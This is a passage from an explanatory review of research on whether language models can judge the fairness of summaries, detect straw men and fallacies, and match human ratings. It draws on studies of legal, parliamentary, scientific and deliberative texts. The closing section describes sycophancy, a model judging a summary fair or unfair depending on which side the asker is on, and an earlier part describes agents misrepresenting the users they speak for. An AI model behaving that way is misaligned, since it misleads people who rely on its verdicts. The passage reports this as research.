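The researchers applied the method to summaries of 1,049 legal opinions and 40 computer-graphics papers, all written by open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Summaries of the legal opinions left out between 28% and 56% of the important facts, depending on which model wrote them and which judge scored them, but misstated only 2% to 6%. They covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. If summaries of opponents follow a similar pattern, a judge that looks only for false statements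 will miss most of their faults. People in a dispute also have motives to leave things out that these models lacked.

Elaraby and Litman compared ARC's scores with two legal experts' ratings of 87 summaries. The experts agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.46, or 0.61 without the summaries on which they differed most. With GPT-4o as the judge, ARC's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' average rating, where 1 is perfect. With a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the correlation was 0.64. These figures are respectable, but simply counting the words a summary shares with the important arguments reached 0.54. ARC's main advantage is that it shows which part of the argument is missing. The comparison doesn't show that a model can work out which parts matter, because people had already marked them.

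When the position belongs to a group, the source may be hundreds of separate arguments, such as those people have made against school uniforms. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o-mini a reference list of the main points on one side of a debate and ask it how many of them a summary covers. In a separate prompt, they ask how many different points the summary makes, which exposes repetition. They run each prompt ten times and average the counts.

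Four people with experience in analysing arguments made the same counts for 126 summaries. The model's coverage scores correlated with the people's average at 0.73 to 0.77, depending on a setting that controls how random its answers are. For repetition, the correlation was 0.79 to 0.85. Older automatic methods reached at most about 0.55 for coverage. The correlation between pairs of people averaged about 0.7, but the model's higher figures don't show that it judged better than they did, because an average of four people's scores is steadier than one person's.

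This method could expose a weak man. A summary of locavorism that gave only the transport argument would cover one of the three points on the list. But the asker would need the list, and a partisan who wrote it might omit the same points the summary omits. The test also used only three debate topics. Checking coverage alone doesn't catch invented points, because a summary that makes every point on the list and adds a false one still gets full marks.

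### Keeping the relations between arguments

A summary can include every claim in its source and still misrepresent how the claims relate. "She would support short caps because rent control reduces new construction" includes both of the columnist's claims, but presents her reservation about rent control as her reason for supporting short caps.

In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Greene and colleagues (2026) check summaries of European Parliament debates for distortions of this kind. They map each debate as a set of arguments, each of which supports or attacks a proposal or another argument. Each proposal starts with a strength of 0.5, which support raises towards 1 and attacks lower towards 0. They then map the summary in the same way and compare the proposals' strengths in the two maps.

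In one debate, members discussed whether to continue the Better Regulation programme. The proposal's strength was 0.47 in the transcript, which indicates slight net opposition. In Claude Haiku's summary it rose to 0.89, because the summary kept three supporting arguments and only one attack. Claude Sonnet's summary kept five supporting arguments and six attacks, for a strength of 0.54. In the two debates the researchers analysed this way, Sonnet's summaries preserved the direction of the balance between support and opposition for 26% and 53% of proposals, and Haiku's for 19% and 47%. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave all four summaries nearly the same score.

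The percentages probably exaggerate the damage. A proposal whose arguments balance exactly in the transcript counts as a failure if the summary favors one side even slightly. The maps also contain errors. When the researchers tested models on 481 pairs of arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the relation correctly in 74% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 68%. They used Haiku for the maps because it was cheaper. One of the "supporting" arguments in Sonnet's summary describes the report under debate as a response to growing problems in the EU's internal market, which barely supports Better Regulation.

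People also find the task difficult. The human coders agreed on 77% of the pairs, with kappas from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic, so Sonnet's accuracy is close to what one could expect. But Cunningham and colleagues did not ask people to rate the summaries, and nobody yet knows whether a reader, or a member of parliament, would consider a summary that scores low on their measures unfair.

### Lost qualifications

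Qualifications are easy to lose because a summary without them stays so close to the original. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for such losses in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of medical and scientific papers. It counted a claim as broader than the original if the summary dropped a limit on who or what the claim applied to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One paper reported that particular weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

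DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries from a medical journal's digest. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

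Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but the result suggests that a general request for accuracy is not a reliable way to preserve qualifiers such as "most" or "short".

People can spot these losses reliably when they know what to look for. According to the published version of the study, an independent coder who didn't know where the texts came from agreed with the original coders with kappas of 0.79 to 0.95, much higher than the agreement on relations between arguments. A model judge might also do better with specific questions, such as whether the summary dropped a "most", than with one about overall faithfulness, but the study tested models only as writers.

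A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing judgment. It compared how widely 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, thought various research conclusions apply. For claims with no stated limits, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", laypeople gave broader ratings than most scientists did, and the models gave the broadest. The models also rated such claims as more credible. This could affect a model's verdict on a summary in either direction. A model that reads "rent control reduces new construction" as a sweeping claim has more reason to object when a summary drops "most studies find", but it may also be more willing to accept the sweeping version.

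A judge cannot account for a qualification that the asker left out of the prompt. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covered one model and a small set of journals from one publisher. Still, if the asker pastes in only the abstract, a summary that overstates the paper can match the supplied text.

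## Can a model recognise a straw man?

To recognise a straw man, a model has to both find the unsupported claims in a summary and decide whether the criticism depends on them.

Suppose two critics reply to the columnist who supports short rent caps after a sudden shock. The first writes, "She would cap rents, but landlords always find ways round caps." The second writes, "She would cap rents, but nobody builds homes in a city where rents can never rise." Both leave out "short" and "after a sudden shock". The first objection applies to short caps as well as long ones, so the omission does little harm. The second works only against permanent caps, which she never proposed. A judge can detect this difference by putting the missing words back into each reply and checking whether the objection still makes sense.

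To recognise a straw man, a judge needs the original position and has to decide which differences from it matter. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) includes a prompt that is meant to address both requirements when a model judges whether a prosecutor's argument misrepresents the evidence. The judge gets the evidence as well as the argument, whereas for other persuasion techniques it gets only the argument. The prompt also lists three things that don't count as misrepresentation: inventing an item of evidence, drawing an aggressive conclusion from an item after restating it accurately, and claiming that the case as a whole is beyond doubt.

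The exception for aggressive conclusions suits disputes well, since a critic may fairly argue that an opponent's view has unwelcome consequences. The exception for inventions doesn't, because an invented view should count as a fault when judging whether a summary is fair, even though the researchers treat invented evidence as a separate technique, false information.

### What fallacy benchmarks contain

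Researchers usually test models on fallacy benchmarks, which are collections of short texts that people have labelled by reasoning error. The model has to choose the same labels. How well its score measures its ability to recognise straw men depends on whether the texts include the position under attack.

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), an early competition to detect propaganda techniques, illustrates the straw man with a dialogue. Mike says that he doesn't believe in any gods, and Zebedee replies that Mike must think the universe created itself. Readers can compare the reply with what Mike said, but the competition used news articles, which often attack a view without quoting anyone who holds it. To label such a passage, people must rely on what they already know about the opponents. A model that gives the same label may be using the same knowledge, or may only be responding to a scornful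 tone.

The LOGIC benchmark has 2,449 examples from educational websites, sorted into 13 classes of fallacy. The class closest to the straw man is the "fallacy of extension", which *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023) defines as attacking an exaggerated or caricatured version of an opponent's argument. This definition is slightly narrower than the usual meaning of a straw man, since a critic can also distort a view without exaggerating it. Some of LOGIC's examples are short dialogues, which can include both sides, but others are single statements that often give only the critic's account of the opponent's view.

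Every example in LOGIC is a fallacy, so a model only has to identify which kind. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) point out in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* that a benchmark without sound arguments can't measure how often a model mistakes a sound argument for a fallacy. A model could do well on LOGIC and still label every fair criticism a straw man.

Researchers could model a better test on *Missci* (2024), a dataset about misrepresented science. Each item combines an inaccurate claim, an accurate premise from the study that the claim misuses, and the faulty reasoning that connects them. In one item, someone applies a finding about a virus's spike protein to mRNA vaccines, assuming that the vaccine's spike protein behaves identically. A similar dataset for disputes would contain a position in its holder's own words, the critic's version of it, and the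 critic's objection, along with some fair criticisms for comparison.

### Naming the fallacy

Researchers rarely publish a separate score for straw men. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) tested six models on LOGIC, a dataset of fallacies. Given only a list of fallacy names, the models chose the right one for 56% to 63% of the examples. OpenAI's o4-mini achieved the best result, 74%, when the researchers supplied typical patterns for each fallacy and similar examples with explanations.

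Accuracy on the fallacy of extension is reported only as "moderate". It is one of five classes that depend heavily on context, and accuracy on these five averaged 22% lower than on the other eight.

One of their examples helps explain the difficulty. A teaching assistant says the homework was harder than expected and proposes a few extra points for students who completed it. The professor replies that students won't work hard in future if everyone gets a perfect score for no reason. The professor has changed how many points the proposal would give, which students would get them, and why.

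The researchers asked four models to write out the structure of this exchange before naming the fallacy. o4-mini wrote that the reply attacks an exaggerated version of the proposal, and chose the right label. Llama 3.3 70B left the assistant's proposal out of its outline. Gemma 3 27B wrote "give extra points" where the professor had said "perfect score", which removed the distortion. GPT-4.1-mini included both proposals but didn't mark any difference between them. The last three models all chose other fallacies. One example can't show how common such errors are, but all three failed to compare the original proposal with the version under attack.

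Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) seem to contradict this in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, where they call the straw man one of the "simpler" fallacies. They had a model write a counterargument to each text, turn it into a question, and use the question to help name the fallacy. This worked relatively well for straw men. But they ranked prompts within each fallacy, so their comparison doesn't show that models recognise straw men more easily than other fallacies. Writing a counterargument may help because it supplies something like the opponent's missing view, though a real opponent might not accept it.

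Models do sometimes check whether an argument misrepresents an opponent. *ArgBench* (2026), another set of tests for arguments, includes a sample of reasoning in which a model raises the fallacy of extension as a possibility but expresses doubt because the speaker is exaggerating their own actions.

### Accusing fair critics

Singh and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5. They don't name the straw man among their fallacies, but the weakness they found could easily affect its detection too. Many fallacies look like sound arguments of the same kind. For example, citing a climatologist about the climate is reasonable, but citing a talk-show host is a fallacious appeal to authority. A detector that flags every citation of an authority would catch the fallacy but also flag the sound argument.

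Benchmarks seldom expose this fault. Two annotators examined 183 supposedly non-fallacious texts from four benchmarks and found only three sound arguments that used the same pattern as one of the fallacies. The rest included bare opinions, off-topic remarks and other kinds of argument. Singh and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write sound arguments that used these patterns. Three people checked 72 of them and confirmed that 67 were valid.

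The table compares how often four detectors wrongly flagged these arguments with how often they flagged ordinary non-fallacious comments from the CoCoLoFa benchmark. ModernBERT is a small model the researchers trained on that benchmark. The other three had no special training and answered without reasoning first.

| Detector | Ordinary comments flagged | Sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern flagged |
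|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

The prompt made a large difference. These figures come from a prompt that asked the models to name the type of fallacy, if any. When the researchers asked only whether a text was fallacious, both Claude models flagged the new arguments less often than they flagged the ordinary comments. So someone who wants to know whether a criticism is fair probably shouldn't start by asking which fallacy it commits.

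A straw man and a fair criticism can both take the form "My opponent believes this, and it would be a disaster." The difference is whether the critic states the opponent's view accurately, so no detector can reliably tell them apart without knowing what the opponent said. If models treat straw men as they treat the fallacies in this study, they will mistake some fair criticisms for straw men even when they have the opponent's original statement, but Singh and colleagues didn't test this.

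### Being swayed by a straw man

A model may be able to name a fallacy and still be persuaded by it. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested only whether fallacies persuade models, using a benchmark called LoFa. They asked six models factual questions, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. They continued only if a model answered correctly and kept its answer when they asserted a wrong one without arguing for it. Then they used one of ten fallacies to argue for the wrong answer for up to three rounds, repeating the question after each round.

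After three rounds of straw-man arguments, Llama 3.1 8B had avoided the wrong answer in 44% of cases, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B in 57%, GPT-4 in 78% and DeepSeek-V3 in 85%. Expressing uncertainty counted as avoiding the wrong answer. All six models were worse at resisting straw men than at resisting the ten fallacies on average. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its resistance to straw men by 13 percentage points on one set of questions, the largest gain for any of the fallacies.

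Some of this persuasion may have come from false evidence rather than the straw man itself, because the software that wrote the arguments used invented facts as well as real ones. But it did this for all ten fallacies, so the false evidence doesn't easily explain why straw men were more persuasive than most. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

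A critic's attack might sway a model judge too, since the judge has to read it before giving a verdict. But the models in LoFa had to defend an answer from memory, while a judge that is given the holder's own text can check the critic's version of the position against it.

### An experiment with four human coders

The most detailed recent evidence on how people and current models judge straw men comes from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026). The study examined the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The phrase became seven times as frequent between 2019 and 2026. Some uses annoyed the researchers, who suspected that writers were often rejecting alternatives nobody would choose.

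In the test, four coders received 151 sentences containing the phrase, with the rejected alternative highlighted and some surrounding text. Most of the sentences came from 2026 papers. The instructions defined a straw man as something that "no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend". For example, guaranteeing correct output on every input would count as a straw man, but using an existing method that someone might prefer would not. The coders could also answer "unsure".

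| Coder | Experience | Straw men marked, out of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Five years after PhD | 42 |
| A2 | Seventeen years after PhD | 7 |
| A3 | First-year PhD student | 40 |
| A4 | PhD in 2026 | 12 |

Kappa between pairs of coders ranged from 0.10 to 0.27, so they agreed only slightly better than chance. Experience doesn't explain the pattern, since A1 and the first-year student marked nearly the same number.

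Given only the definition, GPT-6 models agreed with A1 about as well as the other three people did, with kappas of 0.14 to 0.17 for the models and 0.11 to 0.18 for the people. When the researchers added human-coded examples, the models reached 0.27 with A1 and 0.22 with A2. The examples may have taught the models what a straw man is, or may only have shown them how strict to be.

This task differs from judging a summary of an opponent's position because the coders decided whether any competent author would hold the rejected view, and had no named opponent whose words they could check. Under this definition, a critic who attributes a respectable view to someone who doesn't hold it hasn't made a straw man, but that person would have good reason to complain. Some people also hold views that no competent author would defend, and the definition would count even an accurate report of such a view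 as a straw man, though the critic has done nothing wrong.

### What low agreement means

Low agreement can come from poor judges, a vague category or both. The coders' totals help separate these explanations. A1 marked 42 straw men and A2 only 7. Even if A1 had marked all seven of A2's, their kappa would have been only about 0.22. It was 0.18, because A1 marked six of the seven. They largely agreed on the clearest cases, such as a paper whose result "reflects clarity rather than circular validation". They differed mainly in how many other cases they marked as straw men.

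A1 and A3 found similar numbers of straw men, 42 and 40, but their kappa was only 0.16. That implies they agreed on about 16, when chance alone would produce about 11. So they disagreed about which sentences contained straw men, and a stricter or looser threshold wouldn't fix that.

A single verdict on whether a phrase was a straw man was unreliable, but several together carried some information. A1 had earlier labelled some of the phrases annoying and others legitimate. The other three coders, who judged these phrases without seeing the labels, called an average of 28% of the annoying ones straw men, compared with 12% of the legitimate ones.

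Earlier work also found that people use fallacy labels very differently. In a sample from *MAFALDA* (2023), a fallacy benchmark, one of four people used the label "fallacy of division" three times, while the other three and the official answers didn't use it at all.

Agreement is much higher on textbook cases. Shen and colleagues used a model to check that the arguments in LoFa contained the intended fallacies, and its judgements matched those of five experts more than 95% of the time. But software had generated each of those arguments to contain a particular fallacy, and real disputes include many more borderline cases.

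In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts labelled fallacies in Italian social media posts and discussed their choices over several rounds. The researchers corrected errors but kept the remaining disagreements, and treated both experts' labels as equally reliable. The same approach makes sense for straw men, because a model that disagrees with one careful person but matches another hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

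The low kappas for GPT-6 are weak evidence that it judges straw men badly, though they give no reason to think it judges them well. The question it was asked probably explains part of the low agreement. Readers in Younis's experiment, who could see both the original argument and the restatement, told distortions from faithful versions fairly well on average. Giving GPT-6 both texts would be a much better test of whether users can trust its judgments.

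### Judging charity

None of these studies tests whether a model can judge whether a reading is charitable. A direct test would need passages with several reasonable readings, and critics who had chosen different ones. The model would have to pick the critic with the most reasonable reading. Koupaee and colleagues' ambiguous sentences from meeting summaries would be a start, but in that study the models only had to recognise that a sentence was ambiguous.

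Zamaraeva and colleagues' coding comes closest to a test of charity, because deciding whether a competent author would defend a view is similar to deciding whether a reading is reasonable. Their coders agreed very little, even though they worked in the same field, so a test of charity couldn't treat one person's opinion as the correct answer. It would need several judges and, ideally, the holder's own account of what they meant. It should also include passages with only one reasonable reading. Otherwise, a model that always preferred the most flattering version could score well while approving steelmen the holder never wrote.

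## Do model ratings of fairness agree with human ratings?

Most people who ask a chatbot whether a summary is fair want an overall verdict, not a list of unsupported claims or the name of a fallacy. Researchers can test such verdicts by comparing them with human ratings of the same summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) made this comparison on a large scale with summaries of public opinion, so its results apply mainly to disputes in which a group holds the position being summarized.

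### Asking 4,500 people

The researchers chose ten questions. Five were questions with two opposing answers, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how to change the tipping system. For each question, 300 Americans wrote down their opinions, 3,000 in all. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions, starting with ten at a time.

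Another 4,500 people rated the summaries, six people to each. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then read a summary and scored it from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- representativeness, or how far it reflected the rater's own perspective
- informativeness, or how much useful information it gave
- neutrality, or whether it gave a balanced and unbiased view of the issue
- suitability for policy, or whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it

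They also compared the summary with another one on the same question. The researchers call the whole collection DeliberationBank.

The raters had written none of the summarised opinions and did not see them during the task, so they could judge whether a summary represented their own view but not whether it was faithful to its source. Someone who wants to abolish tipping would probably give a low score to a summary that never mentions abolition, even if nobody being summarised had suggested it. Ratings of neutrality have a similar problem, because an accurate summary of ten people's opinions may look one-sided if nine of them agreed.

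### How closely the models matched people

The researchers gave general-purpose models the same instructions as the human raters, along with each rater's written opinion and the two summaries. No model's scores correlated with the raters' scores above 0.4. Larger models did best, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35 for representativeness and suitability for policy. Overall, the models agreed with people less in paired comparisons than in single ratings.

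The team then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on responses from 3,600 people and tested it on responses from the other 900. Its ratings had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. General-purpose models still did worse than DeliberationJudge when their prompts included a few human-rated examples, as the first three columns of figures show. The last column gives DeliberationJudge's results on two questions outside the original ten.

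| Criterion | GPT-5 with five examples | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with five examples | DeliberationJudge | DeliberationJudge on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Informativeness | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Neutrality | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Suitability for policy | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

GPT-5 did best on representativeness, which mostly requires comparing an opinion with a summary, and worst on informativeness, which depends on how much detail readers find useful. Such preferences are hard to convey in a prompt, but DeliberationJudge may have learned them from the ratings.

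The new questions were about phones in schools and flexible working, and DeliberationJudge lost most of its accuracy on them. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the original ratings also did much worse. One likely reason is that the researchers split the responses into training and test sets at random. Because each summary had six raters, nearly every summary in the main test had also appeared in training with other people's scores, so DeliberationJudge could partly learn which summaries people liked. General-purpose models had no such help on any question. They might match or beat DeliberationJudge on new questions, but the researchers did not test this.

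### How much agreement is possible?

Each response in DeliberationBank came from one person, which limits how high any correlation could be. Some of the variation in ratings comes from things no judge could predict, such as a rater's mood or how strictly they use the scale. If only a quarter of the variation were predictable, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only 0.5, the square root of 0.25. The actual limit is unknown because nobody rated the same summary twice.

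*Whose Values?* (2025) shows how low such a limit can be. People rated the values expressed in social media posts, and a version of GPT-4o trained on some of their ratings had an average correlation of 0.294 with individual raters. This was 46% higher than the correlation between one person and another, which must therefore have been about 0.20. The model matched the average of many people's ratings about as well as the average of eight or more other people did.

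Averaging also helped in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), where people and model judges rated samples of chatbot behaviour. Their ratings of single samples correlated at between 0.14 and 0.60, depending on the trait. For guardedness, the trait with the most agreement, averaging the ratings of each chatbot's samples raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.78. A model's rating may therefore predict the average reader's reaction better than any particular reader's, which limits its use to someone who needs to know how one opponent will react.

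DeliberationBank similarly compared rankings of the five models that wrote the summaries. DeliberationJudge's overall ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.70. With only five models, a random order would correlate at least that well about 12% of the time.

Noisy ratings can't fully explain the general-purpose models' errors, because DeliberationJudge predicted the same ratings more accurately. But the summaries may also have made agreement difficult. When DeliberationJudge scored new summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1, the models' averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. If most summaries are about equally good, small differences in taste account for much of the variation in ratings. Judges would find it easier to agree if some summaries were deliberately distorted. Younis's readers rated distorted restatements more than two points lower than faithful ones on a seven-point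 scale.

The general-purpose judges were also models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may agree with people better, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the test with the leading models of late 2026.

### When the right score is known

Agreement can be much higher when researchers know the correct score in advance. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, tested this on summaries of one political side's view, a task close to judging whether a summary of an opponent's position is fair. People marked the most important passages in sets of left-leaning and right-leaning texts, and a model rewrote these as short points. The researchers then built 370 summaries with known faults by leaving out some points and adding false ones. Some of the false points came from the other side, and others reversed what the text said. For example,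 one summary says that critics of the Florida governor Ron DeSantis praise his plan for an election police force, when they had called it a threat to democracy.

Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, scored the summaries from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated with the correct ones at 0.71 for both coverage and faithfulness. These correlations are far higher than those in DeliberationBank, although Mistral-7B is much weaker than GPT-5. The criteria were countable, the correct scores did not depend on one rater's taste, and the summaries ranged from nearly perfect to very bad. *Framing the Narrative* reports a higher correlation, 0.85, between model and human ratings of political slant.

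Mistral-7B was less reliable at choosing between two summaries of the same texts. It gave the more faithful one a higher score in only 54% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Several other methods were right far less than 50% of the time, which suggests that ties counted as failures, and a five-point scale produces many ties. Even so, two summaries with the same score may not be equally faithful.

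### Summaries written for one side

Each side in a lawsuit has an interest in how people describe the case. For *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 Swiss court decisions. For criminal cases, the prompts asked for a summary by a judge, a prosecutor or a defence attorney, or gave no role. For civil cases, attorneys for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and defence attorney.

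Two other models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, then judged how much each summary favoured one party. They labelled facts from the decision as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to that party and checked which ones the summary included. A summary's score was the share of favourable facts it included minus the share of unfavourable ones. Three people with Swiss legal training also read summaries of ten of the cases and said whether each summary favoured the party.

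Cho and colleagues conclude that the people and the models found the same trends. Both found that summaries written for attorneys generally included fewer facts than neutral ones. On favourability, the match is much looser. The people said that all of o1's defence summaries favoured the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. The models also scored the defence summaries higher than the prosecution ones, but the differences were tiny:

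| Summary of a criminal case | Score from GPT-4o's labels | Score from DeepSeek's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Defence attorney | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| No role | 0.047 | 0.048 |

By this measure, a plain summary favoured the defence more than one written for a defence attorney. The human raters judged whole texts, and the prompt for defence attorneys asked for supporting arguments first and rebuttals of the other side's arguments last. A count of facts doesn't capture this emphasis, so a model judge that only checks which points a summary includes could call a clearly partisan summary balanced.

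The human verdicts are not very reliable either. The kappa for the three annotators' agreement on favourability was 0.47 for criminal cases and 0.28 for civil ones, with only five cases of each kind.

In an earlier step, Cho and colleagues asked a third model, o3-mini, to give each summary a single bias rating from 0 to 10, based on what it left out compared with a legal expert's summary. Summaries written for an impartial judge averaged about 6.5, and those written for a defence attorney averaged only about half a point higher. Someone who saw only the 6.5 might think the summaries for the judge were badly biased, so the score is more informative alongside scores for other summaries of the same case.

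### Defining fairness in advance

Another approach is to define fairness precisely enough for software to calculate it. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, did this for summaries of several news articles about the same event, with at least one article each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. They used five measures:

| Measure | What makes a summary score well |
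|---|---|
| Neutralisation | Most of its sentences are neutral in tone |
| Equal fairness | Left, centre and right get equal shares of its sentences |
| Ratio fairness | Its political mix matches that of the articles |
| Entity coverage | It keeps the people, organisations and places the articles name |
| Entity sentiment similarity | Its attitude to the most often named of these matches the articles' attitude |

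These measures can conflict. If six of ten articles lean left, two are centrist and two lean right, equal fairness requires a third of the summary for each group, while ratio fairness requires 60%, 20% and 20%. If all the articles are hostile to a politician, a calm summary scores well on neutralisation and badly on entity sentiment similarity. A single "fairness" rating doesn't show which definition the rater used, so two people who disagree about a score may be using different ones.

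In a summary of an opponent's position, matching the source matters more than balance. Neither the columnist on rent control nor anyone summarising her has a duty to give equal space to people who want permanent caps. Whether the tone should be neutral is less clear, because neutral wording may remove an insult that her critics would have used against her, but it may also make an angry protest sound like a mild reservation.

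Huang and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models and found that medium-sized ones generally wrote fairer summaries than the largest. They also tried prompts that asked for fairness, and had the largest model in each family choose the fairest of the family's summaries. Neither method reliably improved entity sentiment similarity. The scores came from automatic classifiers rather than human ratings, so they don't show whether readers would consider the higher-scoring summaries fairer. Any classifier error, such as misjudging whether a sentence is left-wing, also affects the scores.

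### Predicting what the holder would endorse

A model can also try to predict how the person whose view is being represented would react. DeliberationJudge does this by using a rater's written opinion to predict that rater's score. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind to write statements that a divided group could support (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

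Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second model, the "personalised reward model", reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings like election votes and shows the group the winner. Members can then criticise the statement, and the system repeats these steps to revise it.

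The researchers compared the system with human mediators, who would earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Group members preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. But when 155 outside raters judged how fairly the statements summarized the opinions, their ratings of the two kinds didn't differ significantly. They did rate the system's statements as clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. So people can apparently prefer a statement that isn't a fairer summary.

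The second model had learned from participants' rankings of statements. It was small and old even in 2024, yet it outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that was only prompted. DeliberationJudge similarly outperformed larger models on its original ten questions. The Habermas Machine also worked on topics outside its training data, perhaps because the researchers could draw on about 5,500 questions. These comparisons with larger models suggest that asking a chatbot "Would she accept this summary?" is not the best way to predict her answer, though current chatbots may be much better at it than Gemini 1.5 Pro was.

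Predicted endorsement has a weakness that matters in disputes, because people readily agree with vague statements. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) found that models predicting agreement were too generous to short, generic statements. The researchers therefore had the model give each statement two scores from 1 to 6, one for agreement and one for specificity, which measures how many of the person's details the statement includes. The final score is

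agreement − *c* × (6 − specificity) / 5

where *c* sets how heavily to penalise vagueness. Suppose that *c* is 2 and the statement is "Housing policy should consider both tenants and builders." The columnist on rent control might well agree with it, so it could get 6 for agreement but only 2 for specificity, for a final score of 4.4. A summary that kept her details and got 5 for agreement and 6 for specificity would score 5.

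This formula would not detect the steelman of her view, because the added argument removes none of her own details and might even raise the agreement score.

Another objection, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe, is that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. When someone summarises an opponent's position, a statement that both sides can endorse may leave out the point they disagree about.

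Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use a language model's predictions to build a statement piece by piece instead of choosing among finished drafts, as earlier systems did. The model estimates how likely each person would be to continue the text in a given way, and the method searches for the statement that scores highest for the person it suits least. On this worst-case measure, it improved on the Habermas Machine. But the probability a model gives a sentence on someone's behalf is only an indirect sign of whether that person would accept it.

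Predictions may also be less accurate for some people than for others. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up on the Habermas Machine, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may misread people who struggle to express their views or don't usually write in standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform that gives users a similar chance to correct a model. An AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views, and then writes opinions and ranks statements for them while they are away. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those based on an interview about the topic (0.649), although only 33 of the opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the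 same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's assumptions about a topic were replacing the information it had about the user. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

Habermolt also uses a model judge to look for misrepresentation. The judge compares each of an agent's recent actions with the notes on its user and scores the risk that the action misrepresents the user. A weekly email shows the user the riskiest action, which they can edit or withdraw. A false alarm takes only a moment of the user's time, but the judge can miss a misrepresentation if the notes are wrong.

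## Does the verdict change with who is asking?

People who ask a chatbot about a dispute usually reveal which side they are on. The columnist who wrote about rent control might paste in her two sentences and a critic's version of them, and ask, "Is this summary of my view fair?" The critic might paste in the same texts and ask, "Is my summary of her view fair?" The right answer is the same both times, but a sycophantic model would tell the columnist that the summary is unfair and the critic that it is fair.

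### Why a model might favour the asker

The usual explanation is preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model to write more like the ones they chose. People often choose answers that agree with them, so the model may learn to agree.

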